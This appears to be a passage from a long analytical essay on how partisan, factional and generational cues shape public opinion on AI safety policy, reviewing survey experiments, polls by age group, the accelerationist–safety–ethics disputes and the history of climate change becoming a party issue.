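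Newsmax presents the poll as showing that Republicans would pay almost twice as much as Democrats for their side's policies. That appears to compare the $65 that Trump's backing adds to a bill's value for his own voters with the $33 that it subtracts for Harris voters. The comparable figures for loyalty are nearly equal, at $65 for Trump voters and $61 for Harris voters. Neither news report gives a dollar figure for Trump voters' dislike of a bill that Democrats support, so these figures can't show which side is more put off by the other's support.

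Seb Wride of Public First told POLITICO that the pollsters had removed the substance of each policy because support for a policy is hard to separate from support for the politician who announced it. But this also left people free to imagine the substance. A Harris voter might suspect that Trump's bill funded its tax cut by reducing health insurance, and could reasonably pay $33 a month to avoid that. Respondents also didn't have to pay any actual money. Raw Story's *Trump voters reach ‘breaking point’ as prices continue to soar* quotes Jessica Piper of POLITICO, who cautioned that even Trump's loyal supporters "have a breaking point" and took Democratic victories in that week's elections as a sign that some had reached it.

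### Who benefits and who is in charge

People can connect a policy with a rival group even when nobody in that group has endorsed it. *How a single detail about Trump radically changes partisan views on immigration* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment that Daniel McDowell and David Steinberg ran in the last week before the 2024 presidential election. They asked 3,000 Americans to rate, on a scale from 0 to 10, whether the country should allow more immigration from Venezuela or Vietnam. Half of the participants also read that most immigrants from that country supported Trump and the Republican Party.

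Without that sentence, Democrats' answers averaged 5.3 and Republicans' 3.0. With it, Democrats' average fell to 4.4 and Republicans' rose to 4.3, narrowing the gap from 2.3 points to 0.1. Strong partisans moved the most, and independents, who averaged 4.2, hardly moved.

The Democrats' fall of 0.9 is the clearer example of a push. The Republicans' rise of 1.3 is harder to interpret, because nearly 80 per cent of the control group assumed that the immigrants would support Kamala Harris. For Republicans, the added sentence therefore both removed an association with the rival party and created one with their own.

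McDowell and Steinberg could not determine whether people were thinking strategically about future votes or simply preferred immigrants who shared their politics. A Democrat who expects new citizens to vote for Trump is responding to an effect of the policy, even if that effect has nothing to do with wages or public services. AI safety measures such as incident reports and audits would not add voters to either party, so if strategy explains most of the result, the result is a poor guide to how people would react to them.

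An experiment on attitudes to spraying citrus crops with antibiotics is a closer parallel. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) defended the safety of the practice in similar ways under Trump and Joe Biden. Burnitt, Gars and Stalinski (2024) showed 5,566 people the same scientific arguments but varied which president's EPA they read about. Support for spraying was 26 per cent lower when the rival party's administration was in charge. People also trusted the agency's evaluation less and gave 15 per cent more to an organisation that opposed spraying.

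The donations suggest that participants were doing more than cheering for their side in a survey. Yet a disguised follow-up found that attributing the decision to the rival administration had no effect, on average, on what they would pay for citrus products. Fear of the fruit should have lowered that amount. Participants may have objected to the decision without feeling personally at risk, or the effect may have worn off.

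An agency that tests AI models would report to a president. Trust in its results could therefore fall among one party's supporters and rise among the other's after an election, even if the same engineers ran the same tests. Some of that distrust would be reasonable if the president's appointees could pressure the engineers. A researcher could estimate how much of the distrust comes from this concern by telling some participants that the agency's staff had legal protection from political interference, then checking whether the gap in trust between the parties' supporters shrank.

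### Where rival cues had little effect

A rival's support puts people off some policies but not others. In *Uncertain Signals*, Ma and Miles (2025) told Americans where the parties stood on a hypothetical free trade agreement. People were less supportive when their own party opposed the agreement or the rival party supported it. In a follow-up experiment, similar information about party positions had no significant effect on opinions about a tax policy or a youth employment policy.

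Ma and Miles suggest that unfavourable cues about trade make people anxious about who will lose from it, and that taxes and youth employment are less likely to cause this uncertainty. People who received an unfavourable cue also looked for more information about trade agreements, which they would have little reason to do if a rival's name were enough to decide their view. If the explanation is right, AI licensing might resemble trade more than tax, because few voters know which firms or workers it would hurt. This is a guess until someone tests it on AI measures.

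The experiments also found that cues that should have made the agreement more attractive changed few people's views. Ma and Miles describe an earlier study by Andreas Dür and Bernd Schlipphak on a proposed trade agreement between the European Union and the United States. In Spain and Germany, people became less supportive of that agreement whether a party they distrusted backed or opposed it. If they had simply wanted to be on the other side from a party they disliked, its opposition should have made them more supportive. Perhaps any mention of a distrusted party made the agreement seem like a political quarrel to avoid.

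An AI company's opponents may therefore be able to reduce support for a bill by pointing out that the company supports it, but not be able to save another bill by pointing out that the company opposes it. That would put anyone trying to pass a new rule at a disadvantage, whatever their party, because a new rule needs support to pass, while existing law stays in place if the rule fails.

### Accelerationists and "doomers"

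People who build AI or write about it for a living have their own rival groups, which don't match the political parties neatly. Many of their disputes involve effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it. Some of its members concluded years ago that advanced AI might kill everyone, and they have helped fund and staff research on preventing this.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that wants technology to advance faster. A Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos announced it in May 2022, and *Forbes* later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist by training. In The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, Nadia Asparouhova explains that the name is a jab at effective altruism. She writes that the movement knows what it opposes, though it may not be sure what it supports, and she counts AI safety among its chief adversaries.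 Supporters add "e/acc" to their online names and call people who want to slow technology down "decels". In an informal Twitter poll, accelerationists split roughly evenly between left and right.

The accelerationist movement named itself after its opponents and gives its members a label to display, so it could easily encourage them to oppose a measure because of who supports it. But its founders have said repeatedly that they support work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems act in line with human interests. They object to people choosing which technologies to build out of fear. Asparouhova, who calls accelerationism "an overdue corrective" to gloom in Silicon Valley, treats this as a serious view of how progress happens.

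A "doomer" is someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe, but people often use the word as an insult for anyone who wants to slow or regulate AI. In a June 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, the journalist Jasmine Sun said that accelerationists had turned it into something like a slur for pessimists who, in their view, would have prevented the Industrial Revolution. Sun has spent time at the AI industry's parties and conferences and has interviewed researchers off the record.

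Qureshi, summarising the interview, calls the opposite way of gaining status "vice signalling", meaning advertising something that outsiders find shocking. The startup Mechanize says it will automate all human labour, and another, Cluely, invites customers to "cheat on everything". Founders who don't mind upsetting people look bold, and talking about precautions would make them look like doomers.

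Sun thinks this matters mainly because so few people have the skills to build advanced AI. If caution seems low-status, talented young people may choose to make models more powerful rather than safer. She added that "doomer" has been an extremely effective insult in Washington. Technical safety research seems to suffer less, partly because respected pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton have warned of the dangers. Status could explain this difference, but so could an honest belief that safety research is useful and regulation is harmful.

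Her account is personal testimony. Having attended the parties, she is well placed to notice which words people use as insults, but she cannot tell how many engineers would have chosen a different career if those words had carried no stigma. Readers also can't check the off-the-record conversations.

### Complaints from inside the camps

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Turning a Blind Eye* (2025) that AI policy seemed to be "negatively polarizing", with accelerationists and safety advocates increasingly defining their positions against each other. He thinks this makes compromise impossible. Safety advocates were obsessed with the super PACs (political spending groups) that accelerationists were preparing, while accelerationists were worrying about SB 53, a California law on transparency for developers of the most capable models.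 Ball considers the law mostly harmless and in many ways good. He warned that both camps were paying too little attention to defenders of the status quo, who usually have more political influence than either.

If SB 53 is as mild as Ball believes, the alarm about it looks like a reaction to the people who wanted it. But an accelerationist might accept that this law would do little harm and still fear that it would lead to 50 different state laws. A safety advocate could also worry about a well-funded campaign against the rules she supports without disliking anyone. Ball's examples show what each side was talking about more clearly than they show its motives.

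Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, has made a similar complaint about the accelerationists' opponents. He still considers himself an effective altruist, but disagrees with most of the movement about whether to slow AI down. He thinks slowing AI has become a "sacred" value that unites much of the community more strongly than its other values do, even though the case for it rests on uncertain factual assumptions. As a small piece of evidence, he said that a prominent member of the community had publicly called him a "sellout and traitor" for helping to start an AI company.

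Some effective altruists thought the insult unreasonable and said that the person who made it did not speak for the movement. Others said that the real grievance was a breach of trust. Barnett had worked at Epoch, a research organisation that studies AI progress, and these critics suspected him of using work funded by donors who cared about safety to speed AI up. Barnett replied that the company was separately funded and that he had no plans to make meaningful use of his Epoch work there.

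People who think a colleague has misused donations would be angry even if they held nothing sacred, so the insult is weak evidence for Barnett's broader claim. A better test would be to ask effective altruists what discovery would make them stop wanting to slow AI down. Someone who could name one, such as a reliable method of alignment, is treating delay as a means to safety, while someone who couldn't might be defending the group's position for its own sake.

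Some historical evidence counts against the idea that delay is a sacred value. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recalls that talk of slowing AI down was more or less taboo among safety advocates until about 2022, because they feared looking like Luddites, the textile workers who smashed machines in the early 19th century. If he is right, safety advocates were at first reluctant to support a slowdown because they didn't want to be associated with a particular group, and many of them came to favour it only later.

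### AI ethics and AI safety

Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety both want to prevent harm from AI. According to Häggström, AI ethics mostly studies present problems such as biased systems, deepfakes and invasions of privacy, while AI safety concentrates on whether people could lose control of much more capable systems, with consequences as serious as human extinction. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who spent a year working on safety at OpenAI, said the two communities despised each other and compared them to the feuding Judean liberation groups in a Monty Python film.

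AI ethicists and the AI safety camp quarrel mainly over attention and money. Some ethicists complain that warnings about extinction divert attention and money from people whom AI already harms. Häggström finds few complaints about ethicists from the safety camp, but he belongs to that camp and might notice its hostility less.

The complaint depends on a factual claim, that concern for one problem comes at the expense of the other, and Häggström cites two preliminary studies that cast doubt on it. Two open letters about AI risk received wide publicity in the spring of 2023. Erich Grunewald examined several measures of attention and resources and found that AI ethics gained substantially over the rest of that year. In an experiment by Daniel Friedrich, people who had read about safety concerns showed more support for dealing with ethical ones. Neither study is conclusive, and other events in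 2023 could have caused the gains Grunewald found. Still, the studies should make an ethicist less hostile to AI safety if her only objection was that it crowds out her own field.

Häggström also offers psychological reasons why some ethicists dismiss extinction risk. One is that many of them see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups, and a danger that would kill everybody does not fit that picture. He admits this is speculative. He turns to psychology because he finds his opponents' arguments weak. This is risky, since people on every side tend to find their opponents' arguments weak.

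The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of both the safety and accelerationist camps, argues that the two camps grew out of the same futurist movements. According to Häggström, Torres concludes that safety advocates who call for a slowdown cannot be trusted, because they will join the race to superintelligence as soon as they believe they have solved alignment. Distrusting a proposal because of its supporters' intellectual origins comes close to opposing it by association. But Torres also rejects superintelligence as a goal, and so has a real disagreement with advocates who only want to delay it.

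Torres's prediction is hard to reconcile with Barnett's complaint. If safety advocates would stop supporting a slowdown once they had solved alignment, then slowing AI is not sacred to them. The two descriptions could fit different people in a large community, which is one reason not to apply either to all safety advocates.

### Facts, costs and power

The camps might oppose each other's proposals even if they had no hostility towards each other, because they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. To take invented figures, suppose two engineers agree that a one-year pause would halve the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people, and would delay medical advances that save 10 million lives a year. One of them puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent. For her, the pause would save an average of

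0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million lives,

which is far more than the 10 million it would cost. The other puts the chance at 0.02 per cent, so by his estimate the pause would save only

0.0001 × 8 billion = 800,000 lives.

He should oppose it. They share values and agree about the costs, but each might suspect the other of belonging to a tribe.

Alliances over AI also suggest that facts influence people's positions. In a public debate in June 2023 on whether AI threatens human existence, Yann LeCun, whom Häggström counts as an accelerationist, and the AI ethicist Melanie Mitchell argued against the safety advocates Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark. Häggström would prefer ethicists and safety advocates to unite against accelerationists, since both groups want more caution. If group loyalty alone decided people's positions, ethicists would be unlikely to side with accelerationists on one question and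 have so much in common with safety advocates on another.

Some disagreements over safety measures are about values. Sun told Qureshi that a few influential people in AI do not mind whether humans stay in control, and that one of them was more worried about humans remaining in charge than about AI taking over. She does not think this view is common in AI companies. Someone who holds it would reject many safety measures, whoever proposed them.

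Other objections are about power, and these are the hardest to distinguish from opposition by association. Sun describes a loose coalition against AI that includes labour unions, social conservatives, environmentalists and defenders of states' rights. Much of their anger is at AI companies' concentrated power. A union member who opposes preemption "because the AI billionaires want it" may mean that it would free the billionaires from state rules, which is a reason to oppose it. Or she may mean that anything they want must be bad. Her reaction to a strict liability law that the same billionaires supported would help show which she meant.

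Researchers could test engineers in a similar way by randomly attributing an unfamiliar transparency rule to an AI safety group, an accelerationist group or nobody. They would also have to ask what each engineer expected the rule to do.

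## Differing from older generations

People sometimes want to differ from older generations. A 22-year-old might oppose a law on AI testing because it sounds like something her grandparents would want, much as a Republican might oppose it because it sounds like a Democratic idea. Polls find differences between young and old people on AI, but most of the possible causes have nothing to do with wanting to be different.

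An age effect comes from a person's stage of life and fades when they move to the next. A period effect comes from events that affect everyone at about the same time. A cohort effect is a lasting difference between people born in one span of years (a cohort) and those born in others, because each cohort went through the same events at the same ages.

Concern about AI among young Americans shows how hard these are to separate. In June 2026, 55 per cent of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). The share was 39 per cent in 2024 and 31 per cent in 2021, according to Pew figures cited in Anadolu Agency's *Young Americans increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

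An age effect alone can't explain the rise, because the group covers the same ages every time. New cohorts can't explain much of it either. Each year one birth year turns 30 and leaves the group, and another turns 18 and joins, so about two of its twelve birth years changed between 2024 and 2026. For that alone to raise concern by 16 points, the newcomers would have to be more concerned than the leavers by

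16 ÷ (2 ÷ 12) = 96 percentage points.

For turnover in the under-30 group to explain the rise, nearly all the people who entered the group would have to be worried, and almost none of those who left it could be. Most of the rise must therefore come from people who were under 30 in both years and changed their minds.

That looks like a period effect, and concern rose among adults of all ages, from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2026. But Pew Research Center found that the rise among people aged 30 and over came mainly in the first two years, while concern among adults under 30 kept rising. Something since 2023 seems to have affected young adults more. Their concern may fade once they have careers, if it rose because they were about to look for their first jobs. If it lasts for life, it is a cohort effect. Pollsters can find out only by questioning people of the same birth years when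 they are 40.

A more specific claim is that a cohort takes a position partly because its elders hold the opposite one. Such a position would not rest on its merits, since it would change if the elders changed sides.

### Why a generation might want to be different

In *The Problem of Generations* (1928), the sociologist Karl Mannheim explained how a cohort can come to think differently without trying to. Young people meet their society's ideas and institutions for the first time, with little earlier experience to compare them with. Mannheim called this "fresh contact". What they meet becomes their idea of what is normal, and they judge later events against it. Someone who first used a chatbot for homework at 13 may therefore see a proposed AI law differently from someone who first used one at 60, even if neither knows what the other thinks.

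Mannheim thought that people born in the same years fully belong to the same generation only if they live through the same upheavals. His example was young peasants in remote parts of Prussia around 1800, who were barely touched by the upheavals that affected young people in the towns. People who live through the same upheaval can still draw opposite conclusions from it, as German youth did in the early 19th century when they divided into romantic conservatives and liberal rationalists. A generation that grew up with AI could likewise produce both accelerationists and campaigners for a pause.

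The psychologist Marilynn Brewer proposed in her 1991 theory of optimal distinctiveness that people want both to belong and to stand apart. They feel interchangeable in a very large group and isolated on their own, so they are most attached to groups that offer company but have a clear boundary. If outsiders start to share whatever marks that boundary, members have a reason to find a new way to set themselves apart.

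A generation has a rough boundary, but tens of millions of Americans are under 30. Brewer's theory suggests that a smaller group would satisfy most of them better, such as a circle of friends who refuse to use chatbots. Some members might lose interest in refusing if their parents started doing it too. Others might continue because they had thought about chatbots and disliked them.

### Wristbands, parties and junk food

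The best evidence that people drop something because another group has adopted it comes from consumer research. In *Where Consumers Diverge from Others* (2007), Jonah Berger and Chip Heath found that people avoided options most others preferred, and even gave up preferences they already had, in areas they saw as expressing identity, such as music and hairstyles. They saw backpacks and stereos as much less expressive of identity.

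Their next paper, *Who Drives Divergence?* (2008), included a field study at a university. Berger and Heath got students in one dormitory to wear a charity wristband, then introduced it to the dormitory next door, which had a reputation for being geeky. About a third of the original wearers stopped wearing it. Few students in a more distant comparison dormitory gave it up, so boredom is an unlikely explanation. Berger and Heath concluded that people diverge to avoid being taken for members of a group they don't belong to.

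The students next door were the same age, however, and wearing a wristband is very different from supporting a policy. Elias Dinas's *Why Does the Apple Fall Far from the Tree?* (2014) is closer on both points because it compares the party loyalties of parents and their children. It used interviews with American high-school students and their parents that began in 1965 and continued for decades. Children of politically engaged parents were the most likely to adopt their parents' party at first, and also the most likely to abandon it later.

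Dinas attributes children's departures from their parents' party to political engagement rather than rebellion. Children who grow up with political conversation tend to follow politics as adults, and they then meet new people, issues and events that give them reasons to reconsider. Someone who never thinks about politics may keep the family party out of habit. A daughter who leaves her parents' party after three years at university may have disagreed with them without wanting to be unlike them. Dinas's results count against reading every break with one's parents as defiance.

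Christopher Bryan, David Yeager and their colleagues tried to use teenagers' defiance of adults to encourage healthy eating. *Harnessing Adolescent Values to Motivate Healthier Eating* (2016) describes their experiment with 536 eighth graders. Some students read about how food companies engineer junk food to be addictive and market it to young children. The text presented healthy eating as a way to resist manipulative adults and stand up for people the companies treat unfairly. Other students read ordinary health advice or material unrelated to food. A day later, in a seemingly unrelated setting, the students who had read about the companies chose fewer sugary snacks.

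A preregistered follow-up, *A Values-Alignment Intervention Protects Adolescents from the Effects of Food Marketing* (2019), tracked purchases in a school cafeteria. Boys bought healthier food for at least three months. Girls came to feel less positive about junk-food marketing, but their purchases did not clearly improve.

These experiments show that an appeal to independence can change what adolescents do, but not how much of the change came from wanting to defy adults, because the same text appealed to justice and contained facts about the food industry. The students also ended up eating what most parents and teachers would have wanted. Adolescents may be ready to oppose particular adults whom someone has given them reason to distrust, rather than adults in general. If so, they could support strict AI rules if they distrusted the people who run technology companies, and oppose them if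 they distrusted elderly senators.

### The cues teenagers use

*Popularity or Partisanship?* (Arceneaux, Dunaway and colleagues, 2025) compared 803 Americans aged 13 to 17 with 1,000 adults. Everyone read four invented tweets, on school prayer, the minimum wage, police shootings and legalising marijuana. The researchers varied whether a tweet agreed with the reader's view, whether it named a party, whether it came from a news organisation or an unknown user, and how many likes and shares it had.

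Likes and shares had no detectable effect on teenagers' or adults' opinions, or on how credible they found a tweet, although the researchers had expected popularity to influence teenagers more than adults. Both groups rated a tweet more than a point lower on a five-point credibility scale when they disagreed with it, and slightly lower again when it named a party.

Party labels also affected teenagers' opinions about the policies themselves. When teenagers disagreed with a tweet, they placed themselves about half a point further from its position on a ten-point scale if the tweet named a party than if it didn't. Arceneaux and colleagues describe this as "something like a backlash effect". Among adults the difference was about 0.2 points and could have been due to chance. The difference between the two age groups could also have been due to chance.

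None of the tweets mentioned what older people thought, so the experiment can't show whether teenagers react against their elders. It does suggest that teenagers already treat politics much as adults do, with the rival party as the group to avoid. Arceneaux and colleagues review earlier research which found that most adolescents share their parents' party, and that adolescents in 2019 disliked the other party much more than a Wisconsin sample did in 1980. A 16-year-old Democrat with Democratic parents has little reason to see older people as a single opposing group.

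### An illustrative model

A small model can show when a wish to differ would outweigh a person's own judgement. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured the quantities in it. Suppose a young woman gains m from supporting a policy she thinks is good, and nothing from opposing it. Whichever side she takes, she loses d times the share of older people who agree with her. If a share s of them support the policy, then

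value of supporting = m − d × s,

value of opposing = −d × (1 − s).

She supports the policy as long as the first value is higher, which is true when

s < ½ × (1 + m ÷ d).

With m = 0.3 and d = 0.8, the limit is ½ × (1 + 0.375), or about 69 per cent. If 60 per cent of older people support the policy, supporting it is worth −0.18 to her and opposing it −0.32, so she supports it. If 80 per cent support it, the values are −0.34 and −0.16, so she opposes it even though she considers it good.

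The same wish to differ can also lead her to support a policy. If she thought the policy was bad, with m at −0.3, she would still support it when fewer than about 31 per cent of older people did. If m were larger than d, she would support it however many older people did.

The model leaves out a great deal. It assumes that the young person knows roughly what older people think, and that agreeing with them can only make her worse off. Many young people would see their elders' support as a mild reason to think a policy is sensible, particularly if, say, an aunt had spent her career in aircraft safety. This effect would work against d and could cancel it.

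### Does politics work like taste?

Political opinions resemble tastes in that changing one has almost no practical consequences for the individual. Changing a stance on AI audits has, if anything, fewer consequences than changing a taste, which can mean buying different music or living with a different haircut.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to mistaken identity. The students in Berger and Heath's study could easily have been mistaken for residents of the dormitory next door, whereas hardly anyone would mistake a 20-year-old for a pensioner because of her views on AI licensing. Age is less obvious online, but people often reveal it in other ways.

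Politics also offers fewer alternatives. Someone who drops a band because her parents have discovered it can choose from thousands of others, but she can only support a bill, oppose it or say nothing. If a young Democrat opposed AI testing to set herself apart from older voters, her friends might take her for a Republican. That risk would discourage her if party mattered more to her than generation, as the experiment with teenagers suggests it often does.

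For these reasons, any effect on opinions about AI policy is probably weaker than the effect on wristbands. People's use of AI is more like a taste than their opinions about regulating it are. A student might stop using a chatbot because her uncle keeps recommending it and still have no opinion about whether its developer should report incidents.

### Age gaps in AI polls

Polls differ on whether young Americans are more cautious about AI than older ones. In December 2025, Fox News (2025) asked registered voters whether the top priority for US policy on AI should be careful development or rapid advancement, and 80 per cent chose careful development. It reported that voters under 30 were more likely to do so than those aged 65 and over. The pattern had reversed five months later, when Fox News (2026) found that 69 per cent of voters under 30 thought it urgent for the federal government to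 address AI regulation, compared with 84 per cent of those 65 and over. When asked whether regulation should put protecting the public or promoting innovation first, 66 per cent of the younger group and 88 per cent of the older group chose protection.

In September 2026, an AP-NORC poll again found the opposite age pattern. It found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and that people under 30 were more concerned than those 60 and over, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

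The wording of the poll questions explains some of this. In December, Fox tied rapid advancement to staying ahead of China, and careful development to risks within the United States. An older voter who worries about China might choose speed on that question, then choose protection in May, when the alternative was only innovation. A younger voter might want AI to slow down without wanting federal officials in charge of it. In the December poll, older voters preferred Congress as the regulator, while younger voters thought the industry should monitor itself.

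The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked several kinds of question in a single survey in June and July, which makes the pattern easier to see:

| Survey and answer | Under 30 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, May: regulating AI is urgent | 69% | 84% |
| Fox News, May: put protecting the public first | 66% | 88% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center: government has done too little to regulate AI | 74% | 70% |
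| Annenberg Public Policy Center: AI's effect on the US will be negative | 47% | 30% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center: AI's effect on jobs will be negative | 69% | 50% |

Young adults expected more harm from AI than older people did, but they were not clearly more supportive of government regulation. Young people therefore tend to look more cautious than older people on questions about the future or speed of AI, but can look less cautious on questions about regulation. In the middle age groups, 64 per cent of people aged 30 to 49 and 67 per cent of those aged 50 to 64 said the government had done too little. The youngest adults answered more like people their grandparents' age than people their parents' age, though all these gaps are small.

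The two organisations also surveyed different populations. Fox interviews registered voters, while only 67 per cent of the young people in the spring survey by Harvard's Institute of Politics said they were registered (Harvard IOP, 2026). The young adults whom Fox leaves out may have different views on government.

Even questions about the speed of AI development do not always get the same result. At the end of May, YouGov (2026) found that 28 per cent of adults under 45 thought AI was advancing at about the right pace, compared with 18 per cent of older adults. The younger group therefore seemed more relaxed, whereas AP-NORC found the young more worried. YouGov's younger group included people aged 30 to 44, who may feel differently from recent graduates, and AP-NORC's poll came after a summer of news about AI agents breaking into other organisations' systems. Most people in every YouGov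 age group thought AI was advancing too quickly.

### Use, jobs and small samples

Using AI could make young people less cautious about it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 37 per cent of adults under 30 had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, compared with 21 per cent of those 65 and over. Of these heavy users, 29 per cent expected AI to harm the country, compared with 54 per cent of people who had not used it. However, people who already like AI are more likely to use it.

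Familiarity with AI no longer seems to make young people very enthusiastic about it. A Gallup survey of 1,572 people aged 14 to 29, conducted in February and March 2026, found that 31 per cent felt angry about AI, up 9 points in a year, while the share who felt excited fell by 14 points to 22 per cent. The 74's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of, and angry about, artificial intelligence* quotes the Gallup researcher Zach Hrynowski as saying that the heaviest users had also become angrier and less hopeful. Use had hardly changed, with about half of those surveyed using generative AI at least weekly, according to Gallup's *Gen Z's AI Adoption Steady, but Skepticism Climbs*.

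Hrynowski's working theory is that students fear AI will take the jobs they have been preparing for. He also thinks revelations about the harms of social media may have made them suspicious. This resembles Mannheim's account, since people who learned as teenagers to distrust one technology may judge the next one by it. Neither explanation involves a reaction to older people's opinions.

Other surveys support the theory about jobs. Harvard IOP's *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025) found that 44 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 29 expected AI to take opportunities away, compared with 14 per cent who expected it to create them. In the spring, 29 per cent of adults under 30 told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that they worried about losing work to AI, but only 8 per cent of people 65 and over, most of whom no longer had a job to lose, said the same. People aged 30 to 49 were the most worried, at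 44 per cent.

For most young people, losing a job to AI is still only a possibility. Talev (2026), in *Youth poll*, reports that 3 per cent of 1,075 people aged 18 to 34 said they had lost a job because of AI, and 24 per cent knew someone it had affected. A graduate who fears for her career might want AI to slow down but see little use in pre-release tests for dangerous abilities, which wouldn't protect her job. She could look cautious in a poll about the pace of AI and indifferent in one about testing without contradicting herself. YouGov (2026) found similarly mixed views in early May. Young adults were more likely than older ones to think AI would bring economic gains for everyone, but also to worry that it would replace jobs they depended on.

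The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed only 213 people under 30, so the margin of error for that group is about 9 points after allowing for how the sample was weighted. A gap between the youngest and oldest groups has to exceed roughly 11 points before it is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between 74 and 70 per cent on regulation could therefore easily be chance, while the 17-point difference on AI's effect on the country is probably real.

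Fox News reports results for groups as small as 100, where the margin of error is about 10 points even before accounting for weighting. The gaps of 15 and 22 points it found in May are probably too large to be due to chance, but it gave no age percentages for the December question, so readers can't judge from its report how reliable the opposite result was.

Small age groups within samples may also help explain why polls disagree about how young people view AI's effect on jobs. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that Gen Z was the most pessimistic generation about AI and employment, whereas CBS News (2026) found in May that younger people were somewhat less likely than older ones to expect job losses. The Yale Youth Poll's *What young voters think about Trump, ICE, Israel, and AI* (2026) had a larger sample, which gave it a margin of error of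 2 points for young voters.

### What would show a wish to differ

Young people who want to differ from their elders could be more or less cautious than them, depending on what the elders think. Someone looking for generational rebellion could therefore cite both Fox polls, even though they show opposite age gaps. An age gap in either direction is not evidence of rebellion by itself.

The size of the agreement is more informative. In May, 88 per cent of voters aged 65 and over wanted regulation to put the public's protection first, well above the model's limit of 69 per cent. If most young voters had m = 0.3 and d = 0.8, most should have chosen innovation, but two-thirds chose protection too. With d still at 0.8, a young voter would need an m above about 0.61 to side with so many elders. Either young voters care more about the policy than the illustrative figures imply, or they care less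 about being different. Some may not know what older people think.

Changes over time give a better test, because young people who wanted to differ from their elders should move away from a view as their elders adopt it. In Pew's figures, concern rose first among older adults, but adults under 30 then caught up with them.

Opposition to local data centres followed a similar course in the two Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys of mostly the same people. Between the spring and the summer of 2026, opposition rose from 41 to 57 per cent among people 65 and over, and from 58 to 70 per cent among those under 30. Data centres raise different questions from AI safety measures, but opinion moves this way when people of all ages react to the same news. A weak wish to differ from older people could still have slightly slowed the rise among the young, and polls like these would not show it.

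Resentment could give young people a motive to differ from older generations. *Young Americans are losing faith in the future — and Trump* (Peck and Talev, 2026) reports that slightly more young adults expected to be worse off than their parents than expected to be better off, and that only 9 per cent thought the country was heading in the right direction. Young people who feel this way might enjoy rejecting whatever their elders favour, but they might also expect the worst from AI because they are pessimistic in general.

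An experiment could distinguish these explanations. Researchers would show young adults a plain description of an AI testing law and randomly assign them to three groups. One group would see only the description, another would also be told that most people over 65 support the law, and the third would be told that most Americans do, because any report of popularity might make a law seem more sensible. If support fell only in the group told about older people, and fell most among those who felt strongly attached to their own generation, a wish to differ would be the most likely cause. As with party cues, the researchers would also have to ask participants what they thought the law would do. They should also run the experiment on older adults, telling them that most young people support the law.

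Splitting a sample the size of Yale's into two groups could reveal an effect of about 4 points. No published study appears to have tried this with an AI safety measure.

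## How a safety issue becomes a party issue: climate, COVID-19 and AI

People can follow their party on AI only after its leaders have taken a position and the news has reported it. In the usual account of how a subject becomes a party issue, the leaders of the two parties first take different positions, and the public learns of them from the news. People who follow politics closely then adopt their party's view. Eventually even less attentive supporters treat the view as part of belonging to the party, and a politician who departs from it has to explain why.

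Edward Carmines and James Stimson worked out much of this sequence in *Issue Evolution* (1989), a study of race in American politics. In 1964, 27 of the 33 Republican senators voted for the Civil Rights Act, compared with 46 of the 67 Democrats. But Barry Goldwater, one of the six Republicans who voted against it, became the party's presidential candidate that summer. Carmines and Stimson concluded that politicians diverged first, that the public then came to see the parties as different, and that voters' own opinions and party loyalties lined up more slowly.

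Gabriel Lenz tested the later steps in *Follow the Leader?* (2012), using repeated surveys of the same people. In the 2000 presidential campaign, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest part of their Social Security contributions in the stock market, and Al Gore opposed the idea. During the campaign, people's opinions of the plan came to match their choice of candidate more closely. Lenz found that this was mostly because voters learned their preferred candidate's position and then adopted it, rather than because they switched to the candidate who agreed with them.

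In the rival sequence, voters or organised groups move first and leaders follow. Eric Schickler argued in *Racial Realignment* (2016) that this happened with race, the issue Carmines and Stimson had studied. He found that by the 1940s, northern voters who liked the Democrats' economic programme already tended to favour civil rights. Under pressure from Black voters and labour unions, state parties outside the South changed their platforms long before national leaders did.

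Both sequences can happen on one subject, as when activists persuade a senator and the senator's admirers then follow her.

### Climate change

Leaders of both American parties once promised to act on climate change. In his 1988 campaign, George H. W. Bush said he would counter the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect", and in 1992 he signed the first United Nations climate treaty. Over the next decade the parties' leaders moved apart. Vice-President Al Gore championed the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which set limits on rich countries' emissions, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. In 2009 the House voted 219 to 212 for a bill to cap emissions, with only eight Republicans in favour.

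The public divided along party lines later. In Gallup polls of the late 1990s, nearly half of each party's supporters said that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about two-fifths of Republicans did.

Most of that gap opened because Democrats became more convinced. The scientific evidence grew stronger in the same years, so a Democrat who followed the science would have moved in the same direction as one who followed Gore. The small fall among Republicans is harder to explain by the evidence, and researchers have usually focused on explaining it.

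Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula looked for the explanation in decades of American news coverage of climate change. They found that organised sceptics appeared less often than many accounts assume. Politicians appeared more and more, and Democrats' messages were frequent and consistently in favour of action. In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), they compared the timing of these messages with polls. Republican scepticism tended to rise after Democratic leaders became more prominent in the coverage, and a survey experiment also pointed to a backlash against Democratic cues.

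On this account, hearing Democrats insist that climate change was real was enough to make Republicans doubt it, even if they heard no Republican deny it. Nicholson found a similar effect when he told people that a rival candidate supported a policy.

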